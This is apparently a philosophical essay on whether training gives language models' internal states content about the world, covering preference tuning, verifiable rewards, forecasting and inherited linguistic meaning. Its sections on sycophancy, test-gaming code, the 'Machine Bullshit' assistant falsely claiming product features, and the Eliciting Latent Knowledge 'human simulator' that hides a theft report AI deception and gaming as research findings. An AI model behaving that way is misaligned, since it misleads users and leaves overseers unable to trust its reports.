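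Suppose the copy learned from texts in which the mistake about Australia is common, so it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.8. The judges prefer "Canberra", and β is 0.5. At the start both ratios are 1, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratios become 4 and 1/4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. If the judges had preferred "Sydney", the same change would have raised the loss to 1.61. Because the loss depends only on changes from the copy, it is not lower for an answer that was common in the training text.

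Williams argues that this matters for functions because fine-tuning on human preferences, unlike pre-training, tends to select against inappropriate outputs "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", and being false is one way for an answer to be inappropriate. Suppose Australia moves its capital to Melbourne, and the judges check the official announcement before they compare the answers "Canberra" and "Melbourne". Their ranking is the opposite of what it would have been a week earlier, which reverses the update, although the prompt and the two answers are the same. So in fine-tuning, unlike in pre-training, the facts make a difference even when the text is fixed, as long as the judges find out about them. Critics reply that judges can reward only agreement with their own beliefs.

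The judges rank outputs, so the argument must still show that training gives functions to internal states. Over many comparisons, training preserves the influence of states that promote true answers and weakens that of states that promote false ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the surviving states have the function of carrying information about the relevant facts. One comparison would not show this, because S might merely mark the answer the judges prefer. The argument is more convincing if S also helps the model say where Australia's parliament sits and where foreign ambassadors live, since all these answers depend on the same fact.

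Coelho Mollo and Millière think that helpfulness and harmlessness, other common standards in preference tuning, also involve the world. Whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording. But a function can involve the world without being truth-directed. A reassuring falsehood may help an anxious patient, and training on helpfulness alone could favour whatever produces it. The judges in the example consider only truth. Real judges often weigh several standards at once, which gives truth less influence on which states training keeps.

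### Errors in a model trained to be accurate

Models trained in this way still hallucinate, meaning they present falsehoods as facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these models' internal states can nevertheless have content about the world, because a state can fail to perform the function that training gave it.

Suppose training kept a family of states because its members usually matched the capitals of countries. When asked about Kazakhstan, the model forms the state for Almaty, which was the capital until 1997. The state doesn't match the current capital, so it fails to perform the family's function and misrepresents Kazakhstan. If the family's only function were to predict text, and most of the relevant texts said "Almaty", the state would be working properly. Feedback on accuracy therefore allows for a kind of error that pre-training on those texts does not.

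Some hallucinations are not errors of this kind. The model might form the right state for Kazakhstan but answer "Almaty" because the user insists on it and later layers favour agreement. The answer would then be false even though the state was true. Or the model might have no information about the mayor of a small village and produce a name through a mechanism that training kept because it produces plausible names. No truth-directed state would be involved in that case, so none would have failed. Some rewards for accuracy can strengthen such a mechanism, because they reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer.

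### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks a model's answers and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The type of check determines which facts the reward depends on. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a formal system, so an invalid proof gets 0 even if it is popular. When a program runs the model's code on a set of tests, the reward depends only on what the code does on those tests. Code that handles the tested inputs and fails on all others still gets 1, so training could favour a state that tracks the tests instead of the problem. An instrument could similarly check predictions of a physical quantity, as a thermometer would for the temperature at a weather station.

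Many tasks of this kind use an answer key instead. The program compares the model's answer with one that somebody recorded earlier, so if that recorded answer is wrong, training rewards a falsehood. For questions of fact, an answer key is much like a human ranking made in advance.

A reward of 1 or 0 also doesn't depend on how sure the model is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confident right answer, and that declining to answer gets the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a one in ten chance of being right therefore gets more reward on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

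### Scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model reports a probability *p* for it. The reward is

1 − (outcome − *p*)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then

0.7[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + 0.3[1 − *p*²] = 0.79 − (*p* − 0.7)²

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model's reward is one minus the squared error of its report. Reporting 0.7 then earns 0.79 on average, reporting 0.5 earns 0.75, and reporting 1 earns 0.70. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that the average reward is highest only when the report equals the true probability. The squared error is called the Brier score, for which lower is better. By contrast, if the model is rewarded only for correct guesses, guessing that the event will happen earns 0.70 on average, however confident the model claims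 to be.

Another strictly proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed, so pre-training already rewards accurate probabilities, but only for the next word in a text. A strictly proper rule therefore doesn't create a function concerning the world unless the outcomes it scores predictions against come from the world.

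Damani and colleagues combine a reward for correctness with the Brier score. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. One might expect the model to learn to give absurd answers with zero confidence, since its confidence would then be perfectly accurate. But if an answer has a chance *s* of being correct, the average reward is *s*² − (*q* − *s*)². With accurate confidence this comes to *s*², so the answer most likely to be right earns the most, and an absurd one earns nothing. The log score doesn't guarantee this. Combined with the same reward for correctness, it would pay 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an answer with an even chance of being right, which is less than the zero that an absurd answer with zero confidence would earn.

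They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, using 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed necessary paragraphs from some of the questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% with the reward for correctness alone and to 62.1% with the combined reward. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with the combined reward. On mathematics problems, it was 0.26 and 0.10 respectively.

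Damani and colleagues trained one model only on whether its answers were correct. It did not state a confidence until they tested it, so none of its updates could depend on whether its stated confidence was accurate. On a teleosemantic account, this stage of training gave its statements of confidence no function, whereas the other model's statements of confidence have the function of matching how often its answers are right.

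### Forecasts scored when events resolve

Training on forecasts can also work without an answer key. A model estimates the probability of an event from information available on a certain date, and a training program scores the estimate against what happened later. When researchers train on past events, they have to hide everything published after that date from the model.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score as the reward. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. In a second experiment they added 100,000 questions generated by software from Lightning Rod Labs, the company where most of the researchers work. On a test set of 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better), and the better-trained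 model scored 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts for each question. Market prices scored 0.151.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), from the same company, repeated the approach with a larger model. They trained it on 5,120 questions with the log score as the reward, then tested it on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104.

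In that experiment, a second language model read later news to decide what had happened. The team argues that the second model's mistakes add only noise, because it never sees the forecasts. But if newspapers all wrongly report that a ceasefire held, training rewards forecasts that it would hold. The reward is still based on text, and it depends on events only as far as journalism is reliable. The feedback still differs from that of pre-training in an important way, because a forecast that repeats a popular opinion gets no reward if later reports contradict it.

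Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained a model to gather evidence. They used 1,028 Polymarket events, all from after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes in pre-training. On several dates before each event resolved, the model searched the news published up to then and gave a probability for each possible outcome. On 230 later events, the outcome it rated most probable was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

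Ye and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by giving several models that could not search the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. These models' Brier scores were between 0.011 and 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both were given the same articles, and by 0.035 when both were given only the question. Much of what training favoured therefore seems to be a better general habit of assigning probabilities, and the rest a better use of evidence about the particular event.

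Researchers can also train on events as they resolve, without reconstructing what people knew in the past. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports an eight-day trial of this approach. Accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose from day to day.

### When a proper reward favours false certainty

Even a strictly proper reward can favour inaccurate forecasts, depending on how the training algorithm uses it. Turtel, Franklin and their co-authors found that 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale when they trained it with the GRPO algorithm, compared with 7.9% after they removed one step from the algorithm.

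GRPO generates several forecasts for each question and compares each one's reward with the average. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards, a step the modified version omits. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 0.7 for an event with a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, slightly raising a forecast increases the reward at a rate of 0.6 if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1.4 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 1.4, the two effects cancel on average. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain comes 70% of the time and the loss 30%, training then pushes the forecast up, and it keeps doing so as the forecast approaches 1.

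Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result for events with any number of outcomes. In their experiments, the extra step made probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right. The arithmetic shows that the update rule can produce forecasts near 0% or 100% even when a model searches and reasons properly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such forecasts as a likely sign that a model isn't doing so, which may be true of some models.

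On an account based on selection history, a state's function depends on what the training updates favoured, not on the reward the developers specified. Standard GRPO could preserve a state because it pushed forecasts of likely events towards certainty, even though this made the forecasts less accurate. A strictly proper reward is therefore not enough to establish a truth-directed function.

### Feedback from action

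A robot can get feedback from the physical results of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two ways of putting a language model into a robot. In SayCan, the model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps and a separate system carries them out. The model isn't trained further on whether the steps succeed, so being in a robot gives its states no new functions. Systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start from models trained on language, or on language and images, and are then trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training plausibly gives some of their states functions tied to physical success. In a later post, they make the same claim about Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series.

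However, the effect of this training depends on how the program scores the movements. These newer models learn partly from recorded actions. If the program only compares the model's movement with a recorded one, the training resembles pre-training with movements in place of words, and success affects it only through the choice of recordings. If the program rewards the robot when a cup ends up on a shelf, the update depends on the cup. A photograph of a cup might produce the same camera image as a real cup, but the robot can put a cup on the shelf only if a real one is there. The fly and the pellet differed in the same way in the frog's case.

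Successful action doesn't always require accurate states. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that if missing a predator could be fatal, it makes sense for an animal's representations to produce many false alarms. Similarly, if training penalises a robot arm far more for hitting a person than for stopping needlessly, it will favour a state that signals a person on slight evidence. Such a state can have world content, and its false alarms can be misrepresentations, but training favoured a tendency to produce them because this kind of training rewards true states only as far as they help the robot act.

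### Where the case is clearest

For facts outside language and mathematics, training a network to forecast public events under a strictly proper scoring rule gives the clearest case of a truth-directed function. This case depends on an update rule that preserves the incentive and a reliable record of outcomes. Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower the average reward, and a forecast's usefulness or popularity cannot make up for inaccuracy. In mathematics, proof checking is at least as good a case, because the reward depends on whether the proof is valid rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

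A probability isn't simply true or false, though, and a 70% forecast need not have been a mistake if the event fails to happen. Ye and colleagues take the best forecast to be the event's probability given the evidence the model has gathered, so matching that probability is the natural candidate for the forecast's function. States that contribute to the forecast may be true or false in the ordinary sense. For example, a state might represent that a bill has enough votes to pass. It will tend to improve the forecast if the bill has the votes and worsen it if not, so training could keep this kind of state because it is usually true. The forecasting experiments measured outputs and did not look for such states, so they are better evidence for a function of the model's habit of reporting probabilities than for a function of any particular internal state.

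Feedback on accuracy may give some parts of a successful forecasting system no truth-directed function. In one version of their experiment, Ye and colleagues let the model keep a notebook of evidence and beliefs from one date to the next. They rewarded each date's forecast separately, so a note received no credit for improving later forecasts, and training did not favour notes for that effect. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, and they suggest the missing credit as a possible reason.

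A single outcome is also weak evidence of which reasoning was good. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the training update strengthens whatever led the model to predict it, including bad reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it. Training over many events reduces this problem, but only for kinds of reasoning that recur across them.

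Feedback in one domain may do little for states used in another. Damani and colleagues found that, on six other sets of questions, training on correctness alone barely changed accuracy (53.9%, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model) and worsened calibration. The combined reward improved calibration on these questions too, so a habit of reporting confidence may carry over more easily than knowledge of particular facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit on their argument, which applies at least to domains where preference tuning has emphasised factual accuracy. Training a model to forecast interest rates, for example, could give truth-directed functions to states concerning central banks. It would give S such a function only if S made some of those forecasts more accurate by matching Australia's capital.

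## The view that feedback confers functions to match human judgement

When people rate a model's answers, a fact about Australia can affect training only by affecting what the raters think or prefer. Some critics conclude that this training gives the model's states functions that concern human judgement. On their view, the state S represents at most that people would judge "Canberra" to be the right answer.

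*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes this position on fine-tuned models, arguing that fine-tuning redirects their representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in annotations of model outputs. The beliefs people express can differ from the ones they hold. If a rater knows the right answer but clicks on a wrong one, the update moves the model towards the wrong answer.

### A borrowed connection to the world

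Cojocariu accepts that preference tuning is a kind of selection and that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy, but objects that training selects among the model's states while the raters have the experience of cities, fires and dogs. In the frog's case, the animal whose signals acquire content also goes hungry when they are wrong. In preference tuning, a rater compares an answer with her own beliefs and gives it a score, and only the score affects the weights. Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from its raters.

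Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until their own writing enters its training data. Preference tuning could correct the model sooner if the settlers rated its answers, but raters on Earth who forgot where the users lived would keep rewarding the old advice.

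*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees in principle that a model's states stay connected to the world. But teleosemantics doesn't require a guarantee, because content depends on the selection that actually took place. An experimenter could feed frogs whenever they snapped at pellets, but that possibility doesn't change what ordinary frogs' signals mean.

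Standards borrowed from human judgement don't always prevent content about the world either. Suppose a trainer hides explosives in one of several boxes and rewards a dog for sitting beside the right one. The explosives don't matter to the dog, and its reward depends on where the trainer believes they are. Its alert still seems to be about explosives, because it responds to their smell. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, was also rewarded for answers that people judged correct, but he responded to the people instead. Hans appeared to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping in response to small movements that questioners made without realising it, and that he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

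### When raters make mistakes

Rater error can favour a model that works like Clever Hans. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and raters reward the one they think is true but are wrong 10% of the time. A state that always promotes the true answer gets an average reward of 0.9, while a state that always promotes the answer the raters will approve gets 1.0. Their rewards differ only on the questions the raters get wrong, and on those questions training favours the state that tracks the raters' verdict.

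This calculation assumes that the model can tell when the raters will be wrong. If their errors are random, the model can't predict them from the question, so its best guess at the verdict is still the true answer, and no state can bring an average reward above 0.9. If six in ten errors concern a recognisable kind of question, such as countries whose largest city is not the capital, a state that tracks the predictable verdicts brings an average reward of 0.96. Training therefore rewards departures from the truth only where raters make systematic mistakes and the model can detect the circumstances that produce them.

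Using several raters can reverse the advantage of tracking a rater's opinion over tracking the truth. If three raters are each wrong about a different 10% of questions and the majority decides, the true answer always wins. A state that tracks the truth then earns 1.0, and a state that tracks the opinion of any one rater earns 0.9. A majority vote doesn't help with mistakes that most raters share.

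A network that earns the full reward may still combine a state that tracks the truth with one that adjusts for raters' predictable mistakes, just as S could work alongside a state that adjusts for careless writers. The calculation with 0.9 and 1.0 is therefore good evidence about the function of the model's answers, but weaker evidence about the functions of the internal states that produce them.

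### Direct translators and human simulators

AI safety researchers have described the same ambiguity as a practical problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine a network that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about the vault by reading the network's internal activity. Developers train the reporter on cases where people can tell whether the diamond is still there.

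The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator puts into words the part of the network's activity that tracks the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people labelled every training case correctly, both give the same answers on those cases, so the reward doesn't favour either and the result depends on which is easier for the network to learn. If people mislabelled some cases because the video was misleading, the human simulator fits the training data better.

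The direct translator's answers may have world content, while the human simulator's answers may have judgement content. But the network behind a human simulator may still track the diamond, since the diamond's location can help it predict the video. So a system's answers can have judgement content while other states in the same system have world content.

### Sycophancy as evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. It matters to the argument because a model can easily detect a user's stated opinion, which may predict when raters will prefer a false answer. In an early study, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

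Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference passes into a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning that uses a second network, called the reward model, to stand in for the raters. In an idealised case, training then changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*kr*)

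Here *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting the user. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if *k* is 1 and 65% if *k* is 2. If the reward for agreeing is instead 1 lower, the rate falls to 8% with *k* at 1. If the model originally agrees only 0.1% of the time, the rate rises only to 0.3% with *k* at 1, even when agreeing has the higher reward.

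To find out how often agreement gets a higher reward, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on these prompts and fell on the others. The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, but scored agreement higher often enough that a model could gain reward by tracking what the user thinks.

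Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement, and each supports assigning a different content to the network's states. A rater may share the user's mistake, in which case training favours the answer that the rater judges true. Or she may know that the answer is false but prefer it because it sounds supportive. Training then favours what people like to read, rather than what is true or what they judge to be true. Much of the evidence on sycophancy could reflect a function of winning approval, so it supports judgement content less directly than it first appears to.

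Recent work has also questioned whether preference tuning causes the changes researchers measure. Many studies count how often a model abandons its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examines 13 checkpoints from before and after post-training, argues that this rate conflates how far a user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes the firmness far more. Suppose a user's remark always lowers the score of "Canberra" by 2 relative to "Sydney". If a model starts with "Canberra" ahead by 3, its probability of choosing "Canberra" falls from 95% to 73% and it keeps its answer. If the lead starts at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27% and the model switches.

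A model may also switch its answer because the user's remark prompted it to correct itself, rather than out of deference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two by testing models on arithmetic problems with known answers, replaying each conversation with and without a remark from the user. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It wrote out its calculations in 15% of replies without a remark, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil remarks they tried. At least 84% of the replies with calculations under those four remarks reached the correct side. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without any visible calculation.

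They also gave ten models 240 moral dilemmas. The models' ranking by how much they yielded to a user's stated opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking by how much they yielded to a challenge without an opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't yield to either. A single learned function of pleasing the user would not easily explain this pattern.

The results for Sonnet 4.6 fit the world reading, but they would also fit if the model were simulating a careful rater who checks arithmetic. Haiku 4.5's answers clearly depend on what the user thinks, though an earlier state in the network could still represent the right result. Because the experiment measured only outputs, it can't distinguish these possibilities or show which kind of training produced the behaviour.

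### Approval without accuracy

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared models before and after preference tuning. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped a user who wanted a feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the products' prices. Across 3,600 scenarios, they varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after tuning for immediate user satisfaction.

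| What the assistant's information showed | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After tuning, more than 80% of responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while the association between the facts and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Misleading but literally true statements also harmed users' choices more than before.

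Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it about the feature in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated

indifference = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and what the model told the user. Indifference rose by 0.285 after tuning. They concluded that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as less committed to reporting them.

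If that is right, some state still distinguished products that had the feature from those that lacked it, and preference tuning changed what later layers did with this information. The tuning therefore did not simply redirect the model's states from facts to human beliefs. However, the assistant's prompt described the products, so the state may have represented only that description. The multiple-choice answers are also outputs, so they are limited evidence about internal states. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so its answer in one context may not reveal what it represented in another.

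The experiment is a poor test of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from feedback about accuracy. In their argument, judges rank answers by truth alone, whereas this tuning rewarded satisfaction, and the users could not check the assistant's answers. The experiment shows that truth may count for little when the standard does not depend on it and the evaluators cannot tell whether answers are true.

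### Why raters approve true answers

Facts can be among the causes of raters' verdicts. For example, a rater who looks up Australia's capital approves "Canberra" because it is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such indirect links to the way we rely on books and instruments to learn about quarks and ancient cities. They accept, however, that a model depends completely on indirect links, and that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

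Critics can answer that the fact makes no further difference to the reward once we fix the verdict. The same is true of whether a frog caught a fly once we fix the nutrients it absorbs, yet few people would conclude that the frog's signal is about its own digestion. An intermediate step, such as the verdict or the absorption of nutrients, matters to a state's content only if the state is in some way adapted to that step.

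Millikan's theory offers a way to tell whether S has the function of matching the country's capital or the raters' verdict. She looks for what she calls a Normal explanation, an account of how a mechanism has historically managed to do its job. In preference tuning, the later layers succeeded when they produced an answer that raters approved. One explanation of their success is that S matched the country's capital, which the raters knew. Another is that S matched the raters' verdict. The second covers more cases, including those where a false answer won approval, but a Normal explanation need not cover every success. For example, a beaver that dives when another beaver's splash raises a false alarm may happen to find food, but this doesn't make the splash mean food.

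Rewards for false answers are similar accidents if the raters made random slips, but not if S responds to whatever predicts the raters' mistakes. Millikan's answer about infected flies suggests the same sensitivity requirement. By that standard, S has judgement content only if it varies with signs of what people will think, such as a user's stated opinion or the popularity of a mistake, even when the facts stay the same.

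The judgement reading therefore explains little about S when raters are reliable. If raters looked up every capital and made a random slip once in a thousand answers, saying that S tracked their verdicts would predict nothing about training that the world reading didn't. The world reading would also explain why a traveller who followed the model's answer found Australia's parliament. A defender of judgement content can reply that the traveller succeeded after training, so that success can't give S its function. This is correct on a theory based on selection history, but it removes only one advantage of the world reading and doesn't support the judgement reading.

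When raters can't check an answer, or systematically prefer a false one, truth explains much less about why feedback reinforced the states that produced it. The same model could then have states that represent the world where raters assessed answers accurately, and states that represent human judgement or approval where they didn't.

### Replacing the rater with a checker

The argument from error applies to any source of reward, including automatic checkers, which have no beliefs or wish to be supportive. If a set of software tests gives the wrong verdict on 10% of programs, a state that tracks what passes the tests earns an average reward of 1.0, while one that tracks whether a program works earns 0.9. This advantage may be easier to exploit than with human raters, because the same tests accept the same faulty code every time.

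Shapira and colleagues consider it a failure of specification when a supposedly objective check rewards bad answers, because a correct check would have distinguished good answers from bad. They distinguish this from a reward model that favours agreement, which may accurately reflect what raters prefer. The difference matters less for a theory based on selection history, since in both cases a state's function depends on what earned the reward.

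How far a checker replaces the rater depends on the kind of check. An answer key reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it, and a language model that learned to grade answers from human ratings reproduces the raters' biases and may add its own. A function concerning software tests has nothing to do with human judgement. The problem almost disappears in proof checking because, unless the software has a bug, no training example separates "the checker will accept this" from "this is valid". The Normal explanation of the reward then includes validity itself.

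Forecasts of public events fall between these cases, since their scores depend on what reporters write. But a model usually can't predict a reporter's mistake before the event happens, so it gains little by tracking the reports instead of the event, except on subjects where the reporting is consistently biased.

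## The view that models inherit functions from human language and testimony

On the views discussed so far, an internal state gets its function from what training favours. But words and sentences had functions before anyone trained a model on them, and a model reuses them in its outputs. Some philosophers argue that the outputs therefore mean what they would mean if a person had written them, even if no state inside the model has content. If S could inherit a function in the same way, it might be about Australia's capital simply because the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is about it.

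### Why people copy words and sentence forms

Ruth Millikan explains language much as she explains the beaver's splash, by what a signal has done that led its users to keep using it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies Millikan's account to language models. On this account, a word or grammatical form is a convention that speakers copy from earlier speakers. They copy it partly because it has served a purpose and partly through historical accident, since English speakers could have used some other sound for dogs.

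The purpose has to serve hearers as well as speakers. Speakers would have little reason to make statements if hearers never believed them, and hearers would have little reason to believe statements if they were hardly ever true. Millikan calls the effect that keeps speakers and hearers using a form of sentence its stabilising function. For the indicative, which we use to state things, this function is to produce true beliefs in hearers, and for the imperative, it is to get hearers to comply. An indicative performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs, as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar, and this correspondence gives the sentence its truth conditions.

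When a liar says that a shop is closed, the sentence still has the function of producing a true belief, because its function depends on the history of that linguistic form, not on what the liar wants. So Millikan can explain what a sentence means on a given occasion without appealing to the speaker's thoughts.

Grindrod's argument starts from the fact that training text is a record of people using expressions for their purposes. To predict where an expression will occur, a model has to pick up on the factors that led people to use it, including the expression's function. When the trained model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", these words appear partly because of their functions. The sentence therefore belongs to the same lineage as the sentences people write, and it means what it would mean if a person wrote it.

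This explains why an accidental copy means nothing. An ant crawling across a beach might leave a trail in the shape of "Nero played while Rome burned", but the purposes people use those words for didn't help to produce the trail. Grindrod also excludes a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, because such a shallow analysis probably won't capture why people used the word. This exclusion is less convincing, because people's purposes also affect which words follow "Canberra" and so help to explain a bigram model's output, though less fully. The account therefore seems to make membership of a lineage a matter of degree.

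Grindrod concluded that pre-training gives internal states no functions concerning the world and that fine-tuning is too marginal to supply them, and then turned to the meaning of outputs. To see whether inheritance can still help S, we need to distinguish what a model's words refer to, what would make its sentences true, and what functions the states that produce those sentences have.

### Reference through chains of use

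Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers, each of whom learned it from another, going back to when the name was first given. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, extend this idea to models. In one of their examples, a friend, Luke, sends the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The message is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Luke can refer to Peano even if he knows nothing else about him, because he belongs to a community that uses the name for that man. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in a model's training text also have a history of such use, and suggest that this history may be enough to connect the model's words to the world.

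Kripke added that the person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Steffen Koch argues that a model doesn't need the intention, because its developers built it to use words as its training texts use them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also do without intentions. They propose that a name in a system's output can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training.

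In Gareth Evans's account of names, some people can only pass on what others have found out. People who met Aristotle could add to the information associated with his name, while later readers can only draw on it. Grindrod argues that a model is in the position of these later readers for every name it uses. On this view, the sceptic is partly right, since a model's words refer only because other speakers have had more direct contact with the world.

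Chains of use don't explain all words equally well. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of the argument for names and for words such as "water", but ask what object a chain for "democracy" would lead back to, and what place "here" would refer to when a model writes it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, explains proper names by chains of use, and words such as those for colours by relations among a model's internal states.

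Reference doesn't require accuracy, as Luke's message shows. A model that writes "Canberra is in Peru" can refer to Canberra, and the chain that connects the name to the city doesn't give any part of the model the function of getting the city's location right. Rhee (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a chain may connect a word with its referent, but it doesn't explain how a model selects and combines the information it associates with that word.

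### Truth conditions and the printing press

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that models, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on what people have written without having beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare. But unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences, so defenders of the view have to explain how a new sentence can get its meaning from old text.

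They begin with a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and keeps its reference. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. A better program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original.

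Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a more general property, intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a false sentence, such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023", can still be intelligible. A model can therefore inherit truth conditions for its sentences even if it often gets facts wrong.

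A machine can produce sentences that inherit functions from human language without its own parts having a truth-directed function. Suppose a printing press prints an atlas containing the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The names refer, the sentence has truth conditions, and on Millikan's account it has the function of producing a true belief, which it fails to perform. Yet every part of the press has worked properly. Whether the press prints truths depends on whether the manuscript is true, but this dependence doesn't give any part of the press the function of representing Australia correctly.

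| What produces "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Do the words refer? | Does the sentence have truth conditions? | Does a state that produced it have the function of being true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind blowing sand | no | no | no |
| A program picking words at random from books | yes | no | no |
| A printing press | yes | yes | no |
| A sincere speaker | yes | yes | yes |
| A language model | yes | yes | depends on how training shaped the state |

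A sincere speaker's belief gets its function from the history of the mechanisms that form her beliefs, not from the sentence she utters. That history would be the same if she had never spoken.

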